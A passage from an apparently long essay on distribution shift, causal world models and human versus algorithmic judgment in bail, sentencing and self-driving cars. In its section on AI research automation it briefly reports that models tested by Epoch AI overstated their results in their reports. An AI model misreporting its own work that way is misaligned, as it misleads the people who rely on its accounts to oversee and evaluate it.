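The absolute scores are harder to interpret. In three human audits of the graphs, people accepted at least 93% of the causal relations as valid, whereas the automatic judge, which is instructed to answer "no" by default, accepted only 54% to 66% of the causal links. When people scored answers, their process scores differed from the automatic ones by about 10 points on average, so the strictness probably comes more from the criterion than from the judge's mistakes. GPT-5.5's score of 64.62% therefore doesn't mean that 35% of its predictions were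 wrong. Wang and colleagues also give no scores for human answers, which would show how high a careful person could score.

A high process score wouldn't show that the predictions were right either, because the score measures whether the text supports a link, not whether the link is true. A clearly argued but false claim about taxis would count as supported.

Comparisons between subjects also depend on the prompt. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.5's process score was 73% for science and 57% for history and society. With a prompt designed for causal reasoning, it was 64% for science and 68% for history and society, although the overall process score hardly changed. Wang and colleagues conclude from the standard prompt that models do better on science, but this doesn't hold for GPT-5.5 with the causal reasoning prompt.

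### "But for" causes and the hiker's alternatives

Courts also use a counterfactual test, known as the "but for" test. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) explains that under this test, an act caused an injury only if the injury would not have happened without it. The test fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. If two factories each leak enough chlorine to injure a hiker, neither leak counts as a cause, because the other would have injured him anyway.

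Legal theorists have a broader test for such cases, which *AUDITA* (2026) applies to failures in systems of several AI agents. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the harm. Each leak qualifies because it is a necessary part of the set containing that leak and the hiker's presence. A model that only deleted one event at a time and predicted the result would miss both causes. None of the benchmarks above tests models on "but for" questions from real cases.

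The hiker's claim that he had no lawful alternative depends mostly on what would have happened if he had acted differently. Answering that doesn't require the model to imagine different rules, since cold and distance work as usual, or usually to contradict anything it has memorised. Once the facts are known, part of the answer can be calculated. If the nearest village was nine kilometres away and he could walk three kilometres an hour in the snow, he would have needed three hours to reach it. But no file states how long he could have survived in wet clothes, so the model has to estimate that from general knowledge.

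The question is narrower than most in WhatIfBench because it concerns one person on one night instead of decades of history. But answering it still requires considering several alternatives. The hiker might have walked on, phoned for help, looked for an open hut or dug a shelter in the snow, and his claim fails if any reasonable lawful option would have kept him safe. If a model judged each of five options correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all five right only 59% of the time.

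The policy results suggest that models would have the most trouble with counterintuitive options. A snow shelter can keep a person alive, even though digging into the snow sounds like a way to freeze. A model that relied on first impressions might too readily judge that the hiker had to break in. Matched pairs of case files could test for this, with one file adding an unlocked refuge nearby and the other adding a refuge buried by snow.

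## What happens when learned systems meet cases unlike their training data?

Hardly any court will have tried someone who walked past a refuge buried by snow, so a model fitted to court files would have few or no similar cases to draw on. Researchers call it distribution shift when the cases a system handles in use differ from those in its training data. The damage depends on what has changed and on whether the model learned the reason for the earlier decisions or only something that usually accompanied it.

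### Kinds of shift

Let x be the contents of a case file, y the correct answer, and p the probabilities in the training data.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of file is, p(x) | A court that mostly heard town break-ins starts to hear mountain ones |
| Label shift | How common each answer is, p(y) | Police charge more innocent people, whose files look like those of earlier innocent defendants |
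| Concept shift | The correct answer for the same file, p(y given x) | The legislature abolishes the necessity defence |
| Task shift | What the system should achieve | The court wants a sentence instead of a verdict |

Real changes usually combine several kinds of shift. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) distinguishes changes in the environment from task shifts, which change the goal. The case of the hiker who breaks in to escape chlorine is an example of extreme covariate shift, because no case of that kind occurred in the record.

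### Estimating the error in advance

Under a pure covariate shift, developers can sometimes calculate the error rate on new cases from old ones. Let ℓ(x) be the model's error rate on files of kind x, measured on old cases that the developers kept out of training, and let q(x) be how common that kind is among the new cases. The error rate on the new cases is

Σ q(x)·ℓ(x) = Σ p(x)·[q(x)/p(x)]·ℓ(x).

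The right-hand side is the old error rate with each case counted q(x)/p(x) times.

Suppose, in an invented example, that 90% of the break-ins in the old record happened in towns and 10% in the mountains, and that the model gets 2% of the town cases and 30% of the mountain cases wrong. Its overall error rate is 4.8%. We can work out its error rate in a district where 80% of break-ins happen in the mountains, without any verdicts from that district, by weighting each old town case by about 0.22 and each old mountain case by 8. The result is 24.4%.

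The estimate becomes unreliable when the old record has few cases of the kind that matters. If only one old case in 1,000 came from the mountains, each mountain case would count 800 times, and the result would depend on a handful of cases. If the record has none, p(x) is zero and the weight q(x)/p(x) is undefined. Suppose 20% of the new district's break-ins happen in towns, 75% in the mountains and 5% during gas leaks. The town and mountain cases contribute 22.9 percentage points of error, and the gas leaks anything from 0 to 5, so the total lies between 22.9% and 27.9%. That range is usable for the district as a whole, but the error rate for the people who fled the gas could be anything from zero to 100%.

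All of this depends on what counts as the same kind of case. A gas leak is new to a model that sorts files by words such as "blizzard" and "chlorine", but a model that sorts them by whether the person would have died outside has been trained on many cases of the same kind. The formula does not show which way of sorting a given model has learned.

### A cue that reverses

Models often learn the wrong cue because it works on their training data. Suppose half the accused in a set of past cases are guilty, and the files offer two cues. Treating arrival by van as a sign of guilt gives the right verdict in 95% of cases. Treating a reported danger outside as a sign of innocence gives it in 85%, since some reports omit the danger and some burglars work in bad weather. A ski district then adopts the model. Burglars there arrive on skis, and stranded visitors leave their vans on blocked roads, so the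 van cue gives the right verdict in only 5% of cases, while the danger cue still gives it in 85%.

A model that uses only the danger gets 85% right in both places. A model that uses only the van drops from 95% to 5%, but training will select it because it has the lower loss on the record. Using both cues doesn't help. If the cues' errors are independent, the odds that the van cue is correct are 19 to 1 and the odds that the danger cue is correct are about 5.7 to 1, so a model that uses both follows the van whenever they disagree and gives the same verdicts as the van-only model.

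The model's confidence is also misleading. When both cues point to the same answer, the model gives that answer a probability of about 99%. In the ski district, the cues agree in 18.5% of cases, and the answer they point to is right in only 23% of those. Further tests in the old district would not reveal this problem, because the van is a reliable cue there.

### Accuracy at home and away

In the ski district, the model that scored better on familiar data did far worse on unfamiliar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that models that do better on familiar data often do better on unfamiliar data too. They compared many image classifiers on both kinds of data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs from WILDS, a collection of data sets built around real shifts such as new places or new hospitals. Accuracy on the unfamiliar data rose almost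 in a straight line with accuracy on the familiar data, across model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

The link between accuracy on data like the training data and accuracy on unfamiliar data was weaker for some artificial distortions of images and for Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue slides whose test slides come from a hospital absent from the training data. If a classifier has learned one hospital's way of staining slides, a slight improvement in its accuracy there may not make it more accurate at other hospitals.

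These results come from image classifiers that are now several years old. The points would also fall on a straight line if every model lost 20 percentage points on the new data, so the line doesn't rule out a large drop in accuracy. And because the line describes accuracy over all the new cases together, a model could get every rare necessity case wrong without moving visibly off it. So a better general model is a reasonable choice for a new district, but its score there is weak evidence of whether it would decide the hiker's case correctly.

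### Giveaway words in court judgments

Court texts contain cues much like the van. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied a data set of about 11,000 cases for predicting whether the court had found a violation. Of roughly 7,000 training cases, 2,600 were complaints that the court had rejected on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline, without examining their merits. The data set labelled these "non-violation" too.

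The court drafts rejections of complaints differently from full judgments. In a rejection, the facts nearly always open with a set sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. A full judgment puts that information in its own section before the facts, so the paragraph numbers in the facts start higher. A model could therefore do well by using paragraph numbers and the word "represented", which have nothing to do with human rights.

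The researchers' first model relied on such cues. Its F1, averaged over the two outcomes, fell from 81.23% to 51.16%, about the level of random guessing, when they deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases. A new model trained without the numbers scored 82.67%, so the rest of the text contained enough information to predict the outcome. But this model had learned other cues. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation reversed its prediction.

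They then asked a specialist in the court's case law to mark which predictive words were legally irrelevant. A second part of the network was trained to recover those words, the length of the text and the accused country from the model's internal representation of a case, while the rest of the model was trained to prevent this. The resulting model scored 81.53%, almost the same as the one that had relied on paragraph numbers. On the same task, the paragraphs it weighted most matched the specialist's choices slightly more often, at 34% compared with 30% for the first model and 28% for a random choice.

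The overlap figures are rough because they come from one specialist's marks on a small set of cases. The accuracy figures are more informative. Three models scored nearly the same on cases like their training data but had learned noticeably different things, and the accuracy of one fell sharply after a change that no lawyer would notice.

Earlier researchers reported accuracies of up to 98.6% on judgments of France's highest civil and criminal court. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) suspects that their models had mostly learned to detect the drafting style. The court typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal and with "alors que" when it overturns the lower court.

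### Later cases and other judges

Later cases can differ from the training data even when nobody changes the way texts are written. Researchers used simple word-based classifiers to predict the outcomes of cases under nine articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. The classifiers got about 75% right when the researchers mixed cases from all years. When the classifiers were trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones, average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on a smaller set of cases from all years worked almost as well as training on the full set, so having less data doesn't explain most of the drop. It may explain part of the largest drop, which came after a ten-year gap, because the training set for the ban on torture had shrunk from 356 cases to 112.

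The right to respect for correspondence shows how such a shift can happen. The wording of the article stays the same, but as email replaces letters, new cases contain words that older ones lack. In the same research, a model given only the judges' surnames was right 65% of the time. The judges serve nine-year terms and cannot be re-elected, so their surnames eventually stop being useful for predicting new cases.

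Zambrano measured how well models predict rulings when the judge changes but the law stays the same. He used 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both, a question on which French law leaves judges wide discretion. For each of 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, he trained a model only on that judge's rulings, then tested it on rulings by that judge and by the others. He also trained a general model on everyone else's rulings.

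Zambrano trained a support vector classifier, a standard method, on rulings by a judge given the pseudonym Jobelin. It had an F1 of 84% on rulings by Jobelin that were held back from training, but averaged 68% on the other twelve judges and fell to 60% on one of them. A random forest, another method, scored 81% on Jobelin's held-back rulings and averaged 75% on the other judges. The size of the drop evidently depends a good deal on the method, as well as on how much the judges differ.

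Some models scored higher on another judge's rulings than on those of the judge they were trained on. A random forest trained on one judge scored 83% on that judge and 92% on another. The test sets hold between 62 and 165 rulings, so differences of a few points could be chance. Each child also counts as one ruling, and each test set is a fifth of a judge's rulings rather than a fifth of the cases. If siblings were in both the training and test sets, a model could have scored well on the judge it was trained on partly by recognising families.

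The comparison with the general model is stronger evidence that judges differ in stable ways. Although the general model had learned from far more rulings, all 13 single-judge models predicted their own judge's rulings better than it did when both used random forests. With each of the other two methods, nine of the 13 did better. A defendant therefore faces a concept shift whenever the court assigns a different judge.

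### When one choice leads to the next

Custody rulings are separate decisions, but each decision a driver makes affects the situation in which the driver makes the next. A system that imitates recorded drivers learns from the situations those drivers got into, which seldom include drifting halfway across a lane line. If the system makes a small mistake and drifts, the recordings hardly cover its new situation, so it is more likely to make a bigger mistake.

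Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε at each step while it is on familiar ground and, after its first error, gets every later step wrong as well. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is

Σ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ], for t from 1 to T,

which is close to εT²/2 when εT is small. With ε = 0.1%, the imitator gets about 4.9 of 100 steps wrong and about 18.8 of 200, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the errors. If each mistake stayed separate, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. The assumption that the system never recovers is harsh, and real systems often do. But a low error rate on recorded steps is still weak evidence of how a long drive will go.

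Systems that imitate past decisions can also confuse the effects of a decision with its causes. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A system trained on recordings that show the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts braking extremely well. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. The extra information makes the system worse, since without a view of the dashboard it would have had to learn from the road.

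A similar problem can arise with a court file that mentions how long the accused spent in custody. The time in custody reflects an earlier official's view of the case, so a model that relies on it will fail when used to advise that official.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic signals.

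Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the outage that Saturday, according to a company statement reproduced by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. But a car will occasionally request a confirmation check before it goes ahead, and that day so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed and answers came late. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) identifies the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals as the main contributors to the gridlock.

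This can happen without any single car making a driving error. In a hypothetical case where a remote team can answer ten requests a minute, no car waits long if five arrive each minute. If fifteen arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, and after an hour 300 cars are waiting. Repeatedly testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal the problem. Stanford CIS adds that some of the stalled taxis were blocking other taxis, which is hard to sort out if the system treats each car as independent.

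The event is therefore weak evidence that the learned driving software misjudged an unfamiliar junction. It is stronger evidence that asking a person for help, a sensible fallback for a rare situation, can fail when every car meets that situation at once. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the company said it would improve how its software handles outages.

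Roadworks have been a more persistent problem. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its cars in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Lane markings and open ramps normally show drivers where to go, but cones override them in a construction zone, so cues that are nearly always right become wrong. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that by the end of July the company had updated its software for closures and construction and was about to return to San Francisco's freeways.

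The update was not enough. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the state ordered the cars off its freeways in November, after what Waymo called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway driving across the United States. The encounters may have repeated the earlier mistake or involved new ones. Either way, preparing the system for the construction zones that had already caused trouble did not prepare it for all the others.

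### Large models on new problems

Large language models have trained on so much text that it is often unclear whether a case is new to them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoids this difficulty by using models trained from scratch in an artificial environment, where the researchers controlled every example. It tested step-by-step reasoning on new tasks, on problems of a different length and on questions in a different format. The reasoning proved brittle beyond the training data in all three kinds of test, and the paper concludes that the models imitate reasoning seen in training.

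This is good evidence that a model can write fluent reasoning steps without having learned a general procedure. It is weaker evidence about commercial models. They are trained on much of the internet, so a change of format that is entirely new to a model trained on a small artificial dataset may be familiar to them.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked leading models to invent a method for training AI that would match one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models used thousands of dollars of computing time on experiments, but the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their reports.

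The test used a single, demanding standard: a discovery that researchers published because it worked, when most ideas people try in this field do not. A fair comparison would also require knowing how often a human team with the same budget and no knowledge of the paper would match the discovery.

Models have solved some problems whose answers could not have been in their training data, because nobody had found them. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, using a system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson, who helped pose the conjecture, reported the result in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026). The same month OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous claim about paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes. Sophie Huiberts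 describes the disproof in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

Future events are also absent from any training set. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring 2026 round, down from 20 points a year earlier. According to Metaculus, the forecasting platform that ran the spring round, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and the professionals answered 99 of them.

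Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of prediction. The test includes questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 forecasters with enough settled market questions and found that 442 had done worse on those questions than they would have by copying the price. None had clearly done better, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Parity on this test may partly mean that the best people and the best models both stay close to a price set by other people.

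### Does it matter whether anyone can check the answer?

Computers can check formal proofs, which may explain much of learned systems' success in mathematics. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being correct, a system that makes 300 independent attempts and can check them will find a correct proof about 95% of the time. Without a checker, it has to pick an attempt at random and will be right 1% of the time. A model that is usually wrong about unfamiliar problems can therefore be very useful if a person or program can recognise its rare correct answers.

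AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but did badly in two case studies on more open questions. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing time to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results.

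The ability to check results explains only part of the pattern. Owen and Bye's agents could measure how well each of their ideas worked, and they still fell far short. Each measurement meant training a model, so 300 attempts take a lot of computing, and a poor score doesn't show what a better idea would look like. Bots do better at forecasting, even though nobody can check a forecast on the day it is made. Developers can learn from thousands of past questions with known answers, and Tesla's next quarter usually resembles its last one.

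The contrast may also be temporary. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the evaluation group METR found that public models can now complete some tasks with checkable answers that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. It also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

A necessity case is hard to check because no program can confirm that the hiker deserved to go free. A court with 300 draft verdicts would still have to judge which of them was right. The case is easy in another respect, because a language model's training text probably covers its ingredients, even with a gas leak instead of a storm, whereas a new training method may need an idea that nobody has written down.

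### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt proved that, under certain conditions, a system needs some grasp of what causes what to cope with unfamiliar cases, even if it has a large stock of useful patterns.

Their theorem concerns an agent that observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a payoff, called its utility U. The agent's regret is the average payoff it loses by not choosing in the best way:

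δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy].

The shifts are local interventions, which change one variable in the environment without regard to the others. For example, someone might fix the temperature at −10 degrees or lower it by five degrees. The theorem also covers random mixtures of such changes. The agent knows which shift has taken place but cannot retrain.

If the agent chooses optimally under every such shift, its choices alone are enough to infer which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, among all those that influence its payoff. If its regret is small but not zero, the inferred causal model is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can choose well under all these shifts.

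An invented example shows how choices can reveal probabilities. An agent guesses whether a hiker outside is in danger and earns a point for a correct guess. An observer wants to find θ, the chance of danger on an ordinary night. The observer tells the agent that someone has made the night dangerous with probability m and otherwise left it alone. The chance of danger is now m + (1 − m)θ, and the best guess switches from "safe" to "dangerous" when this passes one half. If the agent switches at m = 0.375, then θ = (0.5 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.2. If the observer repeats this with the temperature fixed at −10 and at +10 degrees, the two switching points show how much cold adds to the chance of danger. The proof applies the same idea to whole networks of variables.

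The theorem has several conditions:

- The decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine the payoff. Predicting a verdict meets this condition, but driving does not, because other drivers react to the car.
- The best decision must differ between at least some environments.
- The agent must do well under interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it cannot observe.
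- The result holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely balanced ones, such as those where a variable changes how widely payoffs vary but not their average.

Richens and Everitt expect that the condition on decisions can be dropped. The title of a later paper, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), indicates that the result holds "even under mediation", that is, when the decision affects the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a follow-up by Richens and others, extends the argument to agents that pursue goals over many steps.

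The theorem does not show that any existing system has a causal model. No test has put a language model through every possible intervention, and the van-based model in the ski district isn't robust in the required sense. In practice, the theorem is mostly useful for predicting failure. If a system is badly wrong about the causes, some shift of this kind will make it choose badly, however well it scores on cases like its training data.

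The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt point out that a system can't learn one if the training data don't determine it. Even unlimited data on x and y generally can't show whether x causes y or y causes x. In court data, a blizzard can lead to an acquittal, but a judge who has decided to acquit can also write more about the blizzard. Only the first link can exist in a police report, which is written before the verdict. To move from judgments to police reports, a model has to separate how much each link contributed to the old pattern, and the judgments alone may not contain enough information to do that.

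Two gaps in the theorem matter especially for the hiker. It concerns interventions, the second of Pearl's three levels, so even a perfectly robust agent might be unable to determine what would have happened to a particular person on a particular night. Richens and Everitt also say that selection bias is not naturally an intervention. Strong necessity claims are filtered out before trial, which is this kind of selection, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and still give wrong answers when a police force asks about people who previously would have gone home without a charge.

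The argument applies to people as well as machines. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment. She cannot try random decisions to see who recovers, so to choose well from the first day she must already know roughly how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause their symptoms.

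## Are human decision-makers better at spotting exceptions?

A person deciding a case can notice a fact that the designers of a formula left out. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but it doesn't take into account that he has broken his leg. Someone who learns about the broken leg can confidently predict that he will stay at home.

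Meehl nevertheless defended formulas. In clinical prediction, an expert combines the information mentally, while in statistical prediction a fixed rule combines it. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, Meehl reviewed twenty forecasting studies, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the statistical methods consistently did better. Many clinical psychologists reacted with hostility, but later evidence mostly supported him. In 2000, Grove and colleagues combined 136 comparisons and found statistical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. The experts often did as well as the formula, but substantially better in only a few of the studies.

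### Too many broken legs

Meehl accepted that a broken leg justifies overriding a formula that predicts whether a man will go out. Anyone can verify the injury, and a man with a broken leg will almost certainly stay home. But Meehl thought psychologists rarely have information this good about their patients. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in a 1989 review that people who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones.

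An invented example shows how this can happen even to an observant expert. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 100 of them wrong. Ten of the errors involve something as clear as a broken leg, and the expert spots all ten. She also overrides the formula in 40 other cases that look unusual to her, but the formula is right in about 36 of these, the same rate as elsewhere. Her 50 overrides correct 14 errors and introduce 36 new ones, so total errors rise from 100 to 122. She would have beaten the formula if she had overridden it in no more than about 12 of the 40 doubtful cases.

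This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which is reasonable for trips to the cinema but not for criminal trials. If failing to correct one of the formula's errors were nine times as bad as introducing a new one, an override would make sense whenever the formula had more than a 10% chance of being wrong, instead of 50%. Under that weighting, the expert's 50 overrides do more good than harm, although they increase the number of errors. A judge who thinks a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal can therefore reasonably accept some doubtful claims of necessity.

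Meehl also pointed out that a formula can use a clinician's impressions if someone records them as numbers. The person would report the broken leg, and the formula would give it a weight. This works well for facts that come up often. It's less useful for the hiker who fled from chlorine, because nobody could work out how much weight to give a gas leak from a record that contains none.

### Algorithms and judges in New York

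The best-known modern comparison is the New York City bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained an algorithm on the files and outcomes of released defendants and used the differences between lenient and strict judges to test it. In one simulation from the version published in 2018, following the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the courts could have achieved these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

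In the simulation, the algorithm did better on average than New York's judges, even though only the judges could see the defendants. Whatever the judges learned from seeing them evidently did not make up for their other errors. But the judges could have recognised every genuine exception and still done worse overall because they misjudged so many ordinary defendants. The simulation also compared the judges with an algorithm acting alone, so it does not show what would happen if judges received the algorithm's predictions and could ignore them.

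Kleinberg and colleagues also warn that judges may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts. A judge may be especially worried about violent crime, for instance, or about racial inequity. Suppose a judge releases a defendant whenever

p × C < B,

where p is the chance of misconduct, C is the harm the misconduct would do, and B is the benefit of release. With C = 10 and B = 2, she releases people whose risk is below 20%. If a defendant has a small child at home, she might put B at 4 and release him at any risk below 40%. She would then free a father with a risk of 30% and jail a childless man with a risk of 25%. An analyst who assumed that B was the same for everyone would conclude that she had mistaken the father for the safer of the two, when in fact she had predicted both risks correctly.

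The researchers report violent crime and racial disparities separately to check some of these other aims, but they could not check aims that the data don't record. A judge who takes a defendant's child into account may be breaking New York's bail rules, but is not necessarily predicting badly.

A later study of New York City's judges by the economist Ashesh Rambachan found that at least 20% make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct, given what they know about the defendants, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share could be much higher, but his method did not establish such mistakes for most judges.

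### Judges who override a score

In many American courts, judges now see a risk score and can override it, so researchers can study overrides directly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges in one court system did worse than the score when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. They went against 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

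A judge might override the score because she disagrees about who is risky, or because she wants to release more people. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's decisions with those based on the score alone at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of those released miss a court date or face a new arrest before their case ends. If only 11 of the 80 people with the lowest scores would have done so, her choices led to two extra cases of misconduct. The judge will have detained some of those 80 low-scoring people, so the researchers had to estimate what they would have done if released. They looked at how misconduct varied with release rates across judges, who received their cases more or less at random, and extrapolated to a judge who releases everyone.

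On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The researchers estimate that 69% of the judges, give or take about 28 percentage points, did worse than if they had picked the same number of people at random. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so the differences between them were not just luck.

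Judges' pursuit of other aims is a less convincing explanation for their doing worse than the score here than in New York, because the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of the judges still did worse than the score. When they compared judges with the score separately by defendants' race, age, education and seriousness of charge, at least 74% did worse in every group. General leniency toward young defendants, for example, would not explain why most judges also did worse than the score among defendants of similar age.

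The researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 15.9% of those the court did release. Releasing everybody would therefore have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants, but it would have raised the number of people committing misconduct from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free. The same figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, which suggests that the judges often jailed the wrong people. This last estimate is very rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six percentage points.

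The judges in the study generally made up their minds before the hearing, from a written report that included the score. The defendant then appeared by video, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. So the study mostly tests how well people read a file that contains a little more than the algorithm uses. A trial judge who hears the hiker describe the night and a doctor describe his frostbite has much more information, and the study doesn't measure how well judges would use it.

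### What the better judges appear to use

The judges who did better than the score didn't override it more often than their colleagues did, and they treated the facts it uses in much the same way. Years of experience made no clear difference. Police work was the only background that did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to do better than the score.

The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used information that the score leaves out. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts available to the score. The better judges achieved lower misconduct rates than their predicted decisions would have, so the other information they considered was helping them. The other judges did worse than their predicted decisions would have, so the additional information, or how they interpreted it, was making their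 decisions worse.

Some of the harm came from giving weight to the wrong facts. The weaker judges were harsher than the better ones towards defendants with no telephone number or with an address in another state, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more lenient when a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, money, and drug and alcohol problems, and less to race. They also ordered drug or alcohol conditions more often, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail.

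The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they handled a case in which an unrelated defendant, free before trial, had been arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime. The better judges' rate hardly changed. The arrest had almost no bearing on the next defendant, who usually had a low score, but it apparently made that person look more dangerous. The weaker judges seem to have treated a vivid impression as if it were a broken leg, which is close to what Dawes, Faust and Meehl described.

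The evidence about what the better judges do right is weaker. The results for individual judges were so noisy that the researchers put a judge in the better group if the probability of doing worse than the score was below 90%. Even a judge who was 80% likely to do worse than the score would qualify. The better group still beat the score by 1.5 percentage points. But when the researchers added the other details in the written reports to their model, the judges' predictable use of all this information explained only about 0.1 of the 1.5 points, so most of the advantage came from something the model did not capture. The survey answers give some clues about what it was, but they are 28 judges' descriptions of their own habits and cannot establish it.

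### Leniency towards young defendants

Sentencing judges' departures from a risk score are much harder to interpret because these judges have several aims, while bail judges in that city were permitted only one. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. For nonviolent offenders, the aim was to keep many low-risk people out of jail and prison.

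The scores did influence judges. In the 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac compared nonviolent offenders just on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation to avoid incarceration. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges followed the recommendation in fewer than half of the cases that qualified for it. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

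Young people reoffend more, so being young greatly raises a defendant's risk score, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Relative to older defendants, those under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated after Virginia adopted the scores, and their sentences became 12% longer. In simulations where judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 points and 53%. Judges therefore prevented roughly three quarters of the extra punishment that young defendants would have received if judges had always followed the scores.

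Someone who evaluated these decisions only by reoffending would count many of them as mistakes. A judge might send home a 19-year-old with a high score who is arrested again within the year. But the judge may have known this was likely and still thought a long sentence was more than the teenager deserved. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies, including the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, may therefore have overestimated how often judges predict badly. They expect reluctance to jail teenagers to affect bail as well. That may be true of New York, but it fits less well with the mid-Atlantic results, where most judges did worse than the score in every age group the researchers looked at.

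The judges' leniency toward young defendants could also have several explanations. Judges may think young people are less culpable, believe that prison does more damage to a 19-year-old than to a man of 40, or simply find it unpleasant to lock up teenagers. Some of the discretion in Virginia is hard to defend on any ground. In the courts where the scores had the most influence, judges sentenced black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

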